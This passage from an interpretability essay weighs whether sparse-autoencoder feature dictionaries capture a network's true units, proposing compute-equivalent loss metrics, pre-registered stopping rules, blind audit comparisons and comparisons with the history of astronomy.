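| Stop using | a cheaper method does the same job at least as well | compare them blind, with equal time and computing power |

To test the belief, researchers would train dictionaries of several designs and sizes on the same layer and keep only the entries that appear in all of them. Repeated runs of one design are not enough, because they share its biases. They would then run the network on the shared entries alone, and its loss would rise.

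The meaning of such a rise depends on where it starts. Suppose that loss falls with training compute C as

L = E + kC⁻ᵃ

where E is the lowest loss any amount of training could reach, and k and a are constants. If the dictionary raises the loss from L to L′, the network predicts only as well as one trained with this share of the compute:

((L − E) / (L′ − E))^(1/a)

For example, if E = 1 and a = 0.15, a rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to training with 41% of the original compute. An equal rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to training with 1%.

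Researchers have often reported the share of loss "recovered", which compares using the dictionary with wiping out the activations. If wiping them out raises the loss to 11, a dictionary that raises it from 1.5 to 2.0 recovers 95%, which sounds nearly perfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time in a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The SAE researcher Leo Gao agreed in a reply that the usual measure gives "misleadingly big numbers".

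A fair rule would be to stop treating the shared entries as the network's main units if they preserved less than a tenth of the compute and dictionaries ten times larger did no better. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before seeing the result. The claim that existing dictionaries list all of a network's units has already failed, because their errors affect the model's predictions. The network may still have such units, which the dictionaries have missed.

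To decide whether to keep investing in feature dictionaries, researchers could agree on perhaps ten tasks, including hidden-goal audits and edits like SHIFT, and on the best simple method for each. If two successive generations of dictionaries reconstructed activations better but brought no improvement on any of the tasks, the programme would be degenerating in Lakatos's sense, because it would be solving only problems it had created itself. Too little research would be a poor excuse for the lack of progress, since DeepMind's team describes SAE research as "not very neglected". By the team's own account, much of its work in 2024 came close to degenerating in this way. Better selection of latents for steering is more encouraging, because steering is a task at which dictionaries had failed.

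The decision to stop using dictionaries is the easiest to test. For discovery, researchers could plant hidden behaviours in many models and give auditors the same amount of time with and without a dictionary. If the true success rates were 70% with a dictionary and 50% without, it would take about 90 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and AI agents could carry out that many.

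Present evidence already supports different answers for different purposes:

| Purpose | Use a dictionary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept that has good labelled examples | no | simple classifiers do at least as well |
| Steering towards something a prompt can describe | not as a first choice | prompting works better |
| Certifying that a model contains nothing dangerous | no | the danger could lie in what the dictionary misses |
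| Removing a cue that the labels cannot isolate | yes | SHIFT succeeded without separate labels |
| Looking for concepts nobody has named | yes, alongside newer methods | dictionaries have produced findings that people confirmed in other ways |

The answer on certification is the firmest, because a partial list can show that something is present but not that it is absent.

### The case for continuing

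Tests with deadlines can end good research too early. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world, and that asking for a practical payoff steers people away from important scientific discoveries. DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to continue basic science. But it thinks too many researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join would probably do more good elsewhere. The team is arguing for moving some researchers, and it says explicitly that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks need not stop.

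The team also recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a few weeks and extending the limit at most once. This is sensible for a single project, where little is lost by stopping. A whole research programme needs longer, as Copernicus's did.

Feature dictionaries are worth keeping for now because they capture structure that a network acquires in training, and because researchers are still learning how to choose among their entries. They may also be necessary. Cammarata thinks that networks are not tangled, but accepts that studying tangled ones might require some kind of decomposition. His evidence comes mostly from neurons, and the residual stream may be different.

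Lindsey's concern about reasoning that models do not write down makes work on their internals more urgent, but it is not a reason to prefer dictionaries to other methods. Because two large laboratories are now concentrating on shorter-term work, other funders have more reason to support a few long-term projects, including some based on dictionaries.

### Where the historical comparison weakens

Researchers can read every number in a neural network, rerun the same input and switch off any part to see what changes, whereas astronomers could only observe Mercury. This makes Duhem's problem easier, because researchers can often test a suspect assumption separately. Engels and colleagues, for example, kept a dictionary's entries and replaced only its encoder. Researchers should therefore tolerate unexplained residuals for less time than astronomers did, who could wait decades for a decisive observation.

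Interventions can still give misleading results, because other parts of a network may compensate when one part is switched off. DeepMind's team calls this self-repair. A small effect therefore does not prove that the part was unimportant.

Researchers can also test a dictionary method on networks they build with known features, whereas astronomers could not build a solar system to test Le Verrier's method. If a dictionary method cannot recover the planted features, it is hard to trust on a network whose features are unknown. Success is less informative, because researchers tend to plant the kinds of features they expect, and large models may use other kinds.

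The deepest difference is that a network may have no single correct decomposition. Neptune existed whether or not anyone included it in a calculation. But for any invertible matrix R,

Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

so there are endlessly many ways to write the same activation as a sum of directions. A sparsity penalty favours some of them, and the way later layers use the activation may favour others. If these disagree, there may be no true list of units for a dictionary to match. Researchers would then have to choose a description for each purpose, as they choose coordinates for a map. They could still find out that a description was bad, because it would wrongly predict what the network does when they change it.
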